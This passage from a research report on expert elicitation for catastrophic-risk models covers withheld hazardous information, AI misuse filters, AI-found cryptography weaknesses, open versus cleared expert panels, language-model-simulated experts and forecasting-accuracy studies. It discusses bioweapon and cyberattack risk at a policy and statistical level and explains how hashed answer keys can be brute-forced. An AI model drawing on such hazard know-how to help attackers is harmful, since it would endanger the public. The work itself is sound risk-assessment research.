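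Experts can write down their reasons for a single reviewer, who tells the panel only what it needs to know. The reviewer might report that two people misread the question, or that three estimates rest on the same piece of evidence. The reviewer would also learn whether the two experts above had the same route in mind. This preserves more of a Delphi study's benefit than the other protections do, but one more person learns each secret.

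The weakness of this method is that it relies on one reviewer. If that reviewer catches 70% of serious mistakes, 30% get through. A second, equally good and fully independent reviewer would reduce this to 9%, but would also be another person who knows every panelist's dangerous reasons. Two specialists in the same field are unlikely to be fully independent, so the gain would be smaller. There is little evidence on how well such reviewers catch mistakes. Murray and colleagues' test with falsified estimates involved only one reviewer, who had no dangerous information to handle.

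The study's organizers must also decide how long to keep the sealed reasons. If the reviewer destroys them at the end, nobody can steal them, but a later panel can't check whether new evidence has made them outdated. Before destroying them, the reviewer could write a harmless note for each estimate saying when to revisit it, for example once AI systems pass a specified public test.

Before the discussion begins, the panel can agree that anyone may end a topic without giving a reason, and that the facilitator will end it if somebody starts to describe a specific unpublished method. The panel should also decide beforehand what happens to the notes and whom to tell if it finds something defenders need to know, because panellists who have just heard something alarming will struggle to work this out on the spot.

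Stopping a discussion reveals to everyone present that there is something to find. Fixed time limits for every topic make a stop less conspicuous, but they also cut short some useful arguments. Stopping can also bias the model, because it happens most often where somebody knows of a danger. Suppose seven experts give a node a probability of 5%, and the eighth, whose explanation ended the discussion, gives it 40%. The average is about 9%, but it falls to 5% if the modeller drops the eighth expert for failing to justify the answer. The modeller should keep the 40% estimate and record that nobody tested the reason for it.

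For most nodes, outcome questions and a short private screening are enough. Sealed reasons are worth the extra effort when the screening finds a hazard and the estimate could change a decision. A small group is better if the experts disagree so sharply that a reviewer can't resolve the disagreement by passing messages between them.

### What Anthropic and Scale withheld

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the public version of a longer internal document. It argues that the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse meet the company's own standard. Anthropic says the internal version has more detail on proprietary information, preliminary analysis, and information that could help attackers. The details of the threat models, which describe who might attack and how, are "internal only". Anthropic also withholds its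 account of how the protections work on other companies' platforms, citing confidentiality.

The public version does include some of the main assumptions, and it names Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio among those Anthropic consulted. Anthropic expects non-experts to need dozens of answers from an AI system over weeks or months, and its primary analysis provisionally excludes attacks that need only brief help. An outside biologist can dispute this assumption in general terms but cannot check it against the particular routes Anthropic had in mind, where it would most likely fail.

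The same document shows how withheld information can distort a published measurement. Anthropic's misuse filters blocked 64.6% of the questions in WMDP and 72.3% of those in the Virology Capabilities Test, both of which are public. They blocked 100% of the material from the company's own trial of attack planning. Anthropic did not expect the filters to block everything in the public sets, because their creators had left out the questions most relevant to its threat models as too hazardous. A reader who saw only the public results might underestimate the filters, but nobody outside the company can confirm the 100%. Risk modellers face the same problem when they use public benchmarks to measure an AI system's capabilities. If the most relevant questions are missing, an expert has to judge how far the score applies to the node.

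Scale AI, which produces data and tests for AI developers, withholds the questions in its DualChem benchmark for a different reason. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, explains that the company does this so that models have never seen the test. Models learn widely distributed tests, which makes their scores less meaningful. DualChem, introduced in October 2026, contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate research or harm. Scale built it with the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI). According to Sehwag, who led the research, government specialists helped decide its scope and categories.

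Fenkell's reason for withholding questions is to protect the integrity of the test, and it no longer applies once Scale retires the questions. Questions withheld because they are hazardous may never become safe to release. Anyone who withholds test questions should say which reason applies, so that others know whether to expect to see the questions later.

Sehwag published overall results instead. The models averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and about 48% with a language model, which roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer. A risk model can't use that doubling directly as uplift, because the odds of answering a question correctly are not the odds of completing a stage of an attack, and a modeller who can't read the questions can't judge how close the two are.

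### Storing answers only as hashes

A test's creators can also publish the questions and store the answers only in hashed form. A hash function turns any text into a short code that is impractical to reverse. To grade an answer, a computer hashes it and checks whether the result matches the stored code. A tester can then score an AI system without holding a list of correct answers, and anyone who steals the test gets the codes instead of the answers.

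The method works only for answers that have one exact form, because a different spelling or unit produces a completely different code. But short, standardised answers are the easiest to guess. An attacker can find the answer to a four-option question in at most four tries. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 10,000, a computer can hash all the possibilities almost instantly. Even if the function is deliberately slowed to one second per try, checking them all takes less than three hours. The creators can prevent this guessing by adding a secret random string to each answer before hashing it, but then only people who have the string can grade the test.

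Hashing also prevents outside experts from checking the answer key, since the hash of a wrong answer looks just like the hash of a right one. It doesn't reduce attention hazards, because the questions still show what their creators thought was important. It is also a poor way to store experts' reasons, which are long, varied and useful only to someone who can read them.

### AI companies and the cryptography findings

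AI companies also hold hazardous knowledge. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

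The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The methods are an obvious data hazard. The statement gives no reason for withholding the dates, but they could help a rival estimate how capable a model must be to find the same weaknesses. Even the announcement was an idea hazard, because every other laboratory could learn from it that there were weaknesses to find. The companies accepted that risk so that defenders could act. Organisations can move to the newer standards without knowing how the attack works, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. A biological finding would be harder to handle this way if there were no replacement for the weak defence.

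The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had reportedly wanted more than restricted access. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency of unexpectedly fast progress, and that the administration asked them to pause the work. One fear was that China might steal it. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company complied. Unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

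According to the same sources, the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and wants to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and American attempts to control encryption in the 1990s failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. If the proposal goes ahead, modellers who want to question these researchers may face the long waits and citizenship rules that already apply to cleared panels.

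Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. The joint statement cites Goldwasser for the view that adversaries could make similar discoveries even if legitimate researchers slowed down. The statement also provides some evidence for this view, since two competing companies found weaknesses independently. A foreign laboratory could probably do the same, and a pause would leave defenders knowing less while attackers catch up.

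The best argument for a pause is that rivals can't steal a method nobody has developed. Bostrom made a similar point about military research, arguing that a country far ahead of its enemies may only speed up both sides if its discoveries leak. The choice therefore depends on whether adversaries are more likely to steal the work or to develop it independently. Two separate discoveries suggest that independent development is likely, which supports Goldwasser, although both were made at American companies with some of the world's best models. Tighter security also reduces the risk of theft without stopping the research.

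The case shows that the best time for a modeller to ask an expert may be after a disclosure. In October 2026 a few company researchers could probably have estimated the chance of an AI-assisted break in widely used encryption far better than any open panel. But a high estimate, even without reasons, would have revealed that they had found something. The announcement has made that public, so the same researchers could now give a probability with less risk, if their employers and the government let them.

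## What goes wrong when only open-literature experts take part

In October 2026, a panel of independent cryptographers would probably have underestimated the risk of AI-assisted breaks in widely used encryption. Biologists who didn't know about an unpublished obstacle to making a weapon would instead overestimate what attackers could do.

Every openly published risk model depends on what its experts were free to say. If modellers know whether the missing information makes each estimate too high or too low, they can judge how far to trust the result and where a panel of experts with security clearances would help most.

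### Five gaps in the open record

| What the open panel lacks | Usual effect on its estimates | When the effect reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts and failures that nobody recorded | Too few attempts, and too high a chance of success | Attackers hide their successes, as spies do |
| Knowledge of secret state capabilities | States look weaker than they are | Outsiders take a large budget as proof of a working weapon |
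| Practical know-how that never reaches print | Attackers look too likely to succeed | A closed programme found an easier way and kept it secret |
| Knowledge of secret defences | Attackers look too likely to succeed | The secret is a fault in the defence |
| Experts who decline to take part | Risk looks too high, if worried people volunteer most | The worried experts are the ones who have to keep quiet |

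Unrecorded failures distort a model's estimates of both how often groups attempt attacks and how likely they are to succeed. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried several times in the early 1990s to spread biological agents, apparently without killing anyone, and investigators recognised the attempts only after the group's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Righetti (2025) cites an estimate that the sect spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. A panel of open-literature experts in 1994 would have counted no biological attempts by the group and learned nothing from its failures.

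In an invented example, the public record shows four attempts in a decade, two of them successful, but there were really twenty attempts, and the other sixteen failed unnoticed. A panel of open-literature experts therefore puts each attempt's chance of success at 50%, when it is really 10%. The panel still correctly forecasts two successes a decade, because 4 × 0.5 and 20 × 0.1 both equal 2, but it underestimates the uplift from AI. If AI doubles the odds of success, the panel's forecast rises from 2 successes to 2.7, while the true figure rises from 2 to 3.6.

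The errors cancel in the baseline only because both numbers come from the same incomplete record. If an agency released the true number of attempts and the modeller kept the old success rate, the forecast would rise to ten successes, five times the true number. Using secret information to correct only one term of a model built on open sources can therefore make its forecast less accurate.

Some successful cyberattacks are missing too. Murray and colleagues point out that victims can only report attacks they have detected, so a state intrusion that nobody noticed appears in neither count.

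Experts who know only the open literature usually underestimate what states can do, because states keep some programmes secret. The Soviet Union built the largest known biological weapons programme while it belonged to the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. An estimate cited by Righetti puts the programme's cost at $35 billion, fifty times what the United States spent on its own programme. When anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible until investigators visited in the 1990s and traced the outbreak to a military site.

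Secret defences have the opposite effect, leading outsiders to overestimate the risk. Police and intelligence agencies rarely explain how they catch plotters, so outsiders may give an attacker too good a chance of escaping notice. Murray and colleagues also leave defenders' response to AI out of their cyber models, reasoning that attackers will probably adopt it faster. This omission raises the estimated risk further. But governments also classify the faults in their defences, and an open panel that trusts a faulty defence will underestimate the risk.

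Self-selection can raise or lower a panel's estimate. Suppose that of a hundred qualified experts, sixty put a node at 10% and forty put it at 30%, for an average of 18%. If 30% of the more worried forty accept an invitation but only 10% of the other sixty do, the panel's average is 23%. If the acceptance rates are reversed because the worried experts know something they may not discuss, the average is 14%. The modeller sees only who accepted, and can't tell which has happened.

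### Published designs and unwritten skill

In 1964 the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to acquire the bomb, to test how much could be learned from the open literature. The laboratory hired recent physics PhDs with no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb from published sources alone. By the time the experiment ended in 1967, the physicists had put in about three person-years of work, and the laboratory concluded that they had produced a credible design.

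Someone who assumed in 1964 that a newcomer could not design a bomb without secrets would have set that node's probability too low. But this was only one team, and it had help that a real newcomer would lack. The physicists could describe a test to the laboratory's specialists, who sent back a result. They also never had to obtain material or build anything.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi focused on tacit knowledge, which a paper design leaves out. It is skill and judgement that people gain through practice and pass on in person because they cannot fully write it down. Drawing on interviews with weapons designers, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that making nuclear weapons depends so heavily on this knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability if everyone stopped. They noted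 that most later national programmes took longer than the original American one, even though their teams knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

The Livermore experiment and MacKenzie and Spinardi's sociology conflict less than they seem to. Livermore tested whether trained people could produce a design on paper, with expert feedback on request. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote about the whole craft, including the judgement that designers develop by seeing real tests. A modeller can use both by giving design and construction separate nodes, with a fairly high probability for design and a much lower one for construction.

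Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case for biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which uses interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. She found that state programmes were slow and expensive and often achieved less than their sponsors expected. Poor management and secrecy between teams made it harder for skilled people to teach each other. Her findings are a reason not to infer a programme's capability from its budget alone, even when that budget is as large as the Soviet Union's.

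Open-literature experts know from this research that published methods leave out some of the difficulty, but they don't know how much is missing at a particular stage. Papers mostly describe the attempt that worked, so a biologist who has read fifty of them has read about few of the failures. Righetti, who consulted Ouagrham-Gormley and more than thirty other people, calls the laboratory work a hard step but says that the evidence is limited and that sources disagree about how hard the skills are to acquire.

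AI makes the record of past programmes harder to use as evidence. Righetti models an AI "lab coach" that helps people solve problems when an experiment goes wrong. If much of the tacit knowledge is advice that an expert could put into words, such a coach removes part of the barrier, and modellers who rely on the past record will underestimate attackers. The coach changes less if the knowledge is mostly manual skill and long practice. Veterans of closed programmes could say which of their failures good advice would have prevented, and this may be the most useful thing a modeller could ask them.

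### Why a standard correction fails

Even if open panels make predictable errors, a modeller can't correct their estimates with a standard multiplier, because the errors differ from node to node and partly offset each other. In one model, the panel might put the number of attempts at a quarter of the true figure and the chance of success at twice the true figure, making the expected number of successful attacks half what it should be. In a second model, the panel could have the attempts right but overestimate the chance of successful production fivefold and not know about a defence that stops half of all attacks, making the estimate ten times too high. Doubling every open estimate would correct the first model but leave the second twenty times too high.

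The right factor would also change over time, as companies publish findings, governments declassify files and AI lowers old barriers.

Going through the gaps at each node is more useful. The modeller can ask the panel how many failures it would expect to have heard about, or what a defender would have a reason to hide. The answers don't supply the missing fact, but they give some basis for widening the range, often more on one side than the other, and a sponsor can use them to decide which nodes to send to a cleared panel.

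### Shared error and the value of another expert

Averaging many experts' answers cancels out their independent mistakes but not the ones they share. If twenty biologists have never heard of an obstacle, their average answer leaves it out, just as a single biologist's would.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation between experts' errors. Suppose each expert's error has variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation r. The error in the average of n experts then has variance

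σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m experts with completely independent errors would have an error variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With twenty experts and a correlation of 0.5, m is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9.

| Number of experts | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
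| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 272 | 272 | 9.7 | 2.0 |

However large the panel grows, its worth never exceeds 1 ÷ r. At a correlation of 0.5, 272 experts are hardly better than nine.

Agreement on the panel makes this worse, because the spread of the answers reflects only the errors that experts do not share. Suppose twenty experts give an average of 40% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the usual 95% range for the true value is about 36% to 44%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the correct range for the same twenty answers is about 20% to 60%, more than four times as wide.

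The modeller therefore can't estimate r from the answers to a single question. That requires many questions whose true answers are known, and catastrophe models have very few of those. The value of 0.5 is only illustrative, and r could easily be higher on a node where the experts rely on the same few papers and those papers are wrong.

The formula also shows the value of adding someone who learned the subject elsewhere. Doubling the panel from twenty people to forty raises its worth from 1.90 to 1.95. Adding one equally accurate expert whose errors are independent of the others' raises it to 2.9, if the modeller gives that person about a third of the total weight. With equal weights it rises only to about 2.1, because the new expert has just one twenty-first of the total. Murray and colleagues' simulation weights every expert equally, so it would lose most of the benefit. No real expert is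 fully independent, and cleared experts have biases of their own, but a former insider with different experience may still improve the panel more than another dozen readers of the same journals would.

Choosing people with varied CVs may not make their answers much less correlated. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) cites earlier research by Booker which found that experts who solve problems in similar ways tend to give similar answers, and that a shared background, such as attending the same college, matters little. A recruiter should therefore ask candidates how they would approach a question, as well as where they studied. This doesn't help when every approach depends on a fact that none of the experts knows.

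### Who took part in the published studies

Murray and colleagues describe the nine specialists behind their cyber models as a "convenience" sample, meaning people they could readily reach. The 43 people they invited had an established record in the field or had taken part in similar studies. Inviting people from similar studies makes sense because they know what the work involves, but separate studies may then repeat the same people's mistakes.

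The nine specialists estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on a small company. Language models playing the role of experts supplied those estimates for the other eight. Outside specialists reviewed the baseline figures, but they started from finished models, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled the reviewers' views towards the existing numbers. The team advises against using its exact results to make decisions.

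Righetti estimated the risk that one person, or a group of up to five, causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He based his estimates on case studies, comparisons with other fields, interviews and survey data. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction) then reviewed the analysis and gave their own figures.

| | Annual chance today | Annual chance with the assumed AI help |
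|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Median reviewer | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

AI is assumed to raise the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work by ten percentage points, and to help with planning. The ranges in brackets cover 90% of the uncertainty that Righetti and the reviewers recognised.

The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had his analysis when they made their estimates, so the agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be. Righetti acknowledges that any such assessment relies heavily on subjective judgement. He also suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI because it leaves out states and larger groups, which is reasonable if the estimate for lone attackers is sound. But if unwritten obstacles make the laboratory work ten times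 harder than he thinks for every kind of attacker, the figure for lone attackers is ten times too high and may not be a lower bound.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, helped run that survey and published a larger one, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that it already had. The relevant results were new or unpublished when the experts answered, which shows that relying on the open literature can mislead a panel about AI as easily as about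 weapons.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent panel, a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The researchers invited people from a database of conference attendees and authors, asked participants to nominate colleagues, contacted their own professional networks and let experts volunteer. Of the 826 invitations they could track, 163 led to a completed survey. Across all recruitment routes, 214 people finished all three rounds.

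To qualify, experts needed two years in a relevant role or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. These criteria suit a study of 24 kinds of AI risk, but they could exclude a weapons scientist whose work is secret and has nothing to do with AI. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

The panel gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if nobody takes further precautions. "Catastrophe" covers outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so an attack might qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues warn that their panellists are not proven forecasters, that people who nominate themselves may be more worried than other experts, and that 79% of the panellists came from Europe or North America.

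The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 27.5% around the 21% average. The interval shows how much the average might change with another group of similar experts. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise beliefs rather than real-world frequencies. A reader who took the interval as the range for the true risk would be overconfident. With between 34 and 163 raters, a correlation of 0.1 between their errors would make the interval two to four times too narrow for that purpose.

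These recruitment details do not show how many panellists held clearances, but any who did would still have had to leave classified information out of their answers.

The studies also draw on overlapping groups of people. Malcolm Murray, who led the cyber models, is a contributing author of the 272-person study. David Manheim, one of the people Righetti consulted, is also an author of that study, and many of its authors sat on its panel. This overlap is normal in a small field, and it brings in people who understand the methods. But it makes agreement between two of these studies weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies.

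### The Lugar survey

A survey from 2005 is old enough for its answers to be compared with what happened next. Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, ran it to draw attention to the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He and his staff chose 132 experts they knew, and 85 replied, some after Lugar telephoned them. Booker and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory reanalysed the published answers.

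| Attack within ten years | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 29.2% | 20% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 32.6% | 20% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radiological "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 39.8% | 40% |

For each kind of attack, answers ranged from 0% to 100%. None of the attacks had happened when Booker and colleagues published their analysis in 2024. They call the experts' predictive ability poor, which slightly overstates the evidence. If the four averages had been exactly right and the risks independent, there would still have been a 20% chance of ten years without any of the attacks. As an illustration, Booker and colleagues combined the nuclear answers with the absence of attacks, and the ten-year average fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%. The survey probably overstated the risk, but the size of the error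 can't be judged from the absence of attacks alone.

Gaps in the open record could explain an overestimate, because experts who hear about few failed plots and few secret defences will think success too likely. Booker and colleagues quote critics who have a simpler explanation. These critics say that people who worry about threats are more likely to become security experts, and that a greater threat makes their expertise more valuable. The survey did not collect the experts' reasoning, so nobody can now separate these causes. In the answers that Booker and colleagues reconstructed from the published charts, the type of weapon and the time period explained only about 8% of the variation.

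Many respondents also answered questions outside their own subject. Almost everyone answered almost every question, on topics from nuclear smuggling to biological terrorism, though Booker and colleagues doubt that anyone was an expert in all of them. An unusually large number of answers fell between 50% and 59%, probably because many people chose exactly 50%, which can mean "I don't know".

Lugar warned readers that this was not a scientific poll, but of the 119 documents that Booker and colleagues found citing the survey, 105 used it uncritically or with only mild reservations. Lugar also reported that the combined risk of an attack over five years was as high as 50%, although no question had asked for a combined risk. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce the figure from the averages or medians, though treating the four five-year medians as independent risks gives 48% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9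 × 0.85 × 0.75). Twenty years later, Righetti repeated the 50% as the experts' own estimate.

### Language models posing as experts

Some researchers use language models in place of human experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had a model play five cybersecurity experts, including a malware analyst and a threat analyst who used to work in intelligence. The simulated experts then went through a Delphi study in minutes instead of months.

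Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method by hiding an AI system's published score on a cybersecurity benchmark and having the simulated panel estimate it from the remaining scores. The correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.87 and 0.95 across three benchmarks and two models. They then gave the simulated panel the 2025 pilot study's question about malicious software. The panel simulated with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from one group of humans by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two groups of humans differed from each other by 16.6 points.

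These results are good for questions that published evidence can answer, but they provide little evidence about questions that depend on secrets, because a model can draw only on its training text and what the user supplies. Describing the model as a former intelligence analyst makes it sound like someone who has read classified files, but doesn't give it the information in them. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced all five characters with identical superforecasters, the estimates moved by an average of only 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They conclude that the structure of the process matters more than the knowledge attributed to each character.

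Five characters played by one model therefore provide much less independent judgment than five people would. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the panel would be worth about 1.1 independent experts. Close agreement between the model and human experts is also limited reassurance, because both may have learned from the same papers and missed the same facts.

Another test by Lorenz and Fritz shows that the model's estimates depend heavily on the evidence supplied. On one benchmark, their correlation with the true scores was near zero or negative when the model was given only anonymous numbers, and above 0.85 when it was also given descriptions of the benchmark and the AI systems. An open study cannot supply such descriptions for a node that depends on a secret. An agency could supply them on an approved computer, but then it would be running a classified elicitation.

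In the cyber models, simulated experts differed most from human experts when estimating quantities. For the ransomware attack, Murray and colleagues found that the two groups' probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These quantities are among the inputs with the sparsest public records. The human experts lacked those records too, so the difference doesn't prove they were right, but it is a reason not to rely on simulated experts alone for these numbers.

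This happened in the state espionage model, where secrecy hides most of the evidence about both attackers and defences. The simulated experts predicted that the AI systems of the time would hinder attackers, so they lowered several inputs slightly. Together, these small cuts reduced the total risk substantially, to below the baseline. Murray and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the simulated experts' ranges, which were narrower than the baseline's and so lowered the average. Someone who has run such operations might have rejected the conclusion at once, or confirmed it.

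Language models can still help an open panel. They can read far more than any specialist, including obscure reports in other languages, and find published facts that a human panel has overlooked. They can also recalculate a risk model under hundreds of assumptions. Lorenz and Fritz suggest leaving a model's core quantities to humans and using simulated experts for less important paths. This is sensible if the modeller has first checked that a path looks unimportant because of evidence, not just because nobody has published anything about it.

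## Whether access to secrets makes estimates more accurate

Experts with security clearances can know facts that an open panel lacks and still give worse estimates. Researchers have compared forecasters with and without access to secrets, but mostly on political events rather than the kinds of events a catastrophe model covers.

### What secret knowledge should add

The case for recruiting cleared experts is strongest where a government has observed an event and kept it secret, such as a foiled plot, a failed stage of a weapons programme or a successful intrusion. Experts who rely on the open literature cannot supply this information, however many are recruited.

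A mathematical argument also shows that experts who learn a relevant fact and use it correctly will be more accurate on average. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In the invented attack model used earlier, production succeeds with probability 0.3 if it is easy and 0.02 if it is hard. Open-literature experts give the easy case a probability of 0.3, so they forecast 0.104. If those beliefs are reasonable, their expected score is 0.104 × 0.896, or 0.093. An expert who knows which case is true can expect

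0.3 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.7 × (0.02 × 0.98) = 0.077

which is 18% better. The argument assumes that the secret is true and that the expert gives it the right weight.

### How access can mislead

Secrecy also hides facts from people with security clearances. To protect a source, an agency may circulate three reports without revealing that they came from the same person. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a weapons programme exists, and each report would triple the odds if it were independent. Three independent reports raise the probability to 87%, but one report repeated three times raises it only to 43%. An analyst who cannot see where the reports came from may arrive at the higher figure.

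People can also give secret information more credit than it deserves. In experiments reported in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, by Travers and colleagues, people judged secret information to be higher quality than public information and gave it more weight. A cleared expert may therefore trust a weak intercept over a good journal article.

Careers and budgets also affect estimates. An agency that has just missed an attack will want to avoid missing another, and analysts who contradict its established view usually need better evidence than those who agree with it. Anyone in the field can criticise a published paper, but errors in a classified report are harder to catch because it has few readers, and many of them rely on the same sources as its writers.

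### The claim that amateurs beat analysts by 30%

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the best forecasters in a government tournament had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret data. People still cite this as proof that access to secrets does not improve forecasts.

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran the tournament for four years. The Good Judgment Project won it with thousands of volunteers and called the top 2% of them superforecasters. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) lists oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe as typical subjects.

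Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues compared the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts on a classified network trade shares in possible events for points. The price of a share serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability. The comparison covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's article appeared, so his figure cannot be the final result, and its source is still unclear.

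The most important qualification is that the result depended on how the project combined its volunteers' answers, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of studies that compare forecasters with specialists. The best method was an algorithm rather than a group of superforecasters. It took recent forecasts from both ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1.

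| The project's forecast | Compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best algorithm | Clearly better, with a Brier score of 0.15 against 0.23 |
| Volunteers' own prediction market | About the same |
| Simple average of volunteers | Notably worse |

Nobody ran the same algorithm on the analysts' forecasts, so the 34.7% difference may be mostly due to the algorithm. Goldstein and colleagues also chose that algorithm after seeing the results, although they reported that several others came within 2% of it. No data exist comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

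The comparison between the two markets is more informative because both sides used a similar method. It suggests that access to secrets gave the analysts no large advantage on these questions. But the analysts' market seems to have had little trading, which makes a market less accurate and could have hidden an advantage. Some analysts may also have treated the market as a break from work and bet on subjects they knew little about. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found a much larger difference in accuracy between elite and ordinary forecasters than between markets and polls, so the choice of participants could matter more than the format or access to secrets.

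### The same analysts before and after reading

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, came closer to testing whether access improves accuracy. They took 99 questions from 41 restricted intelligence reports and recruited five experienced analysts who were allowed to read the reports. For each assigned question, the analysts gave their own probability, read the report, judged what probability it implied, and then revised their own estimate.

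Reading the reports did not clearly make the analysts' estimates more accurate. Their revised probabilities were closer to the truth in 113 cases and further away in 91, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before they read the reports, their estimates were off by an average of 37 percentage points. The probabilities they inferred from the reports were off by an average of 42 points, and those from the analysts' market by 30.

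In 37 cases a reader revised an estimate away from the report's conclusion, and 32 of those revisions made the estimate more accurate. Stastny and Lehner infer that the readers learned from the evidence in a report even when its forecast was wrong. These cases are a small part of the data, but they are a reason to show a cleared panel the underlying evidence before the agency's own estimate.

Mandel's (2019) reanalysis, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, seems to show a much larger benefit. In his table, the readers' Brier score was 0.194 before they read the reports and 0.150 afterwards, compared with 0.188 for the market. Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, argues that the readers' own beliefs probably influenced what they thought the reports implied, which makes the reports' measured accuracy unreliable.

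The 0.150 looks doubtful, though, because Mandel's table gives those scores a standard deviation of 0.355. Scores between 0 and 1 with that average can have a standard deviation of at most 0.357, and only if every forecast was either exactly right or completely wrong. The readers' first estimates had a standard deviation of 0.238, so it is unlikely that nearly all their revised ones were 0% or 100%. Someone should check the raw data before relying on the improvement.

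Even if the improvement were real, it would be unclear whether the secrets caused it, because the reports also contained specialists' analysis and no group read an equally good report based on public sources.

### Good forecasts from Canadian analysts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) provides the best evidence that people with access to secrets can forecast well. Mandel and Barnes collected 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011 in reports on the Middle East and Africa. Internal versions of the reports included a numerical probability for each forecast, and outside specialists later recorded what had happened.

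The forecasts fell on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases and explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for giving every event the overall average probability. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder and more important questions.

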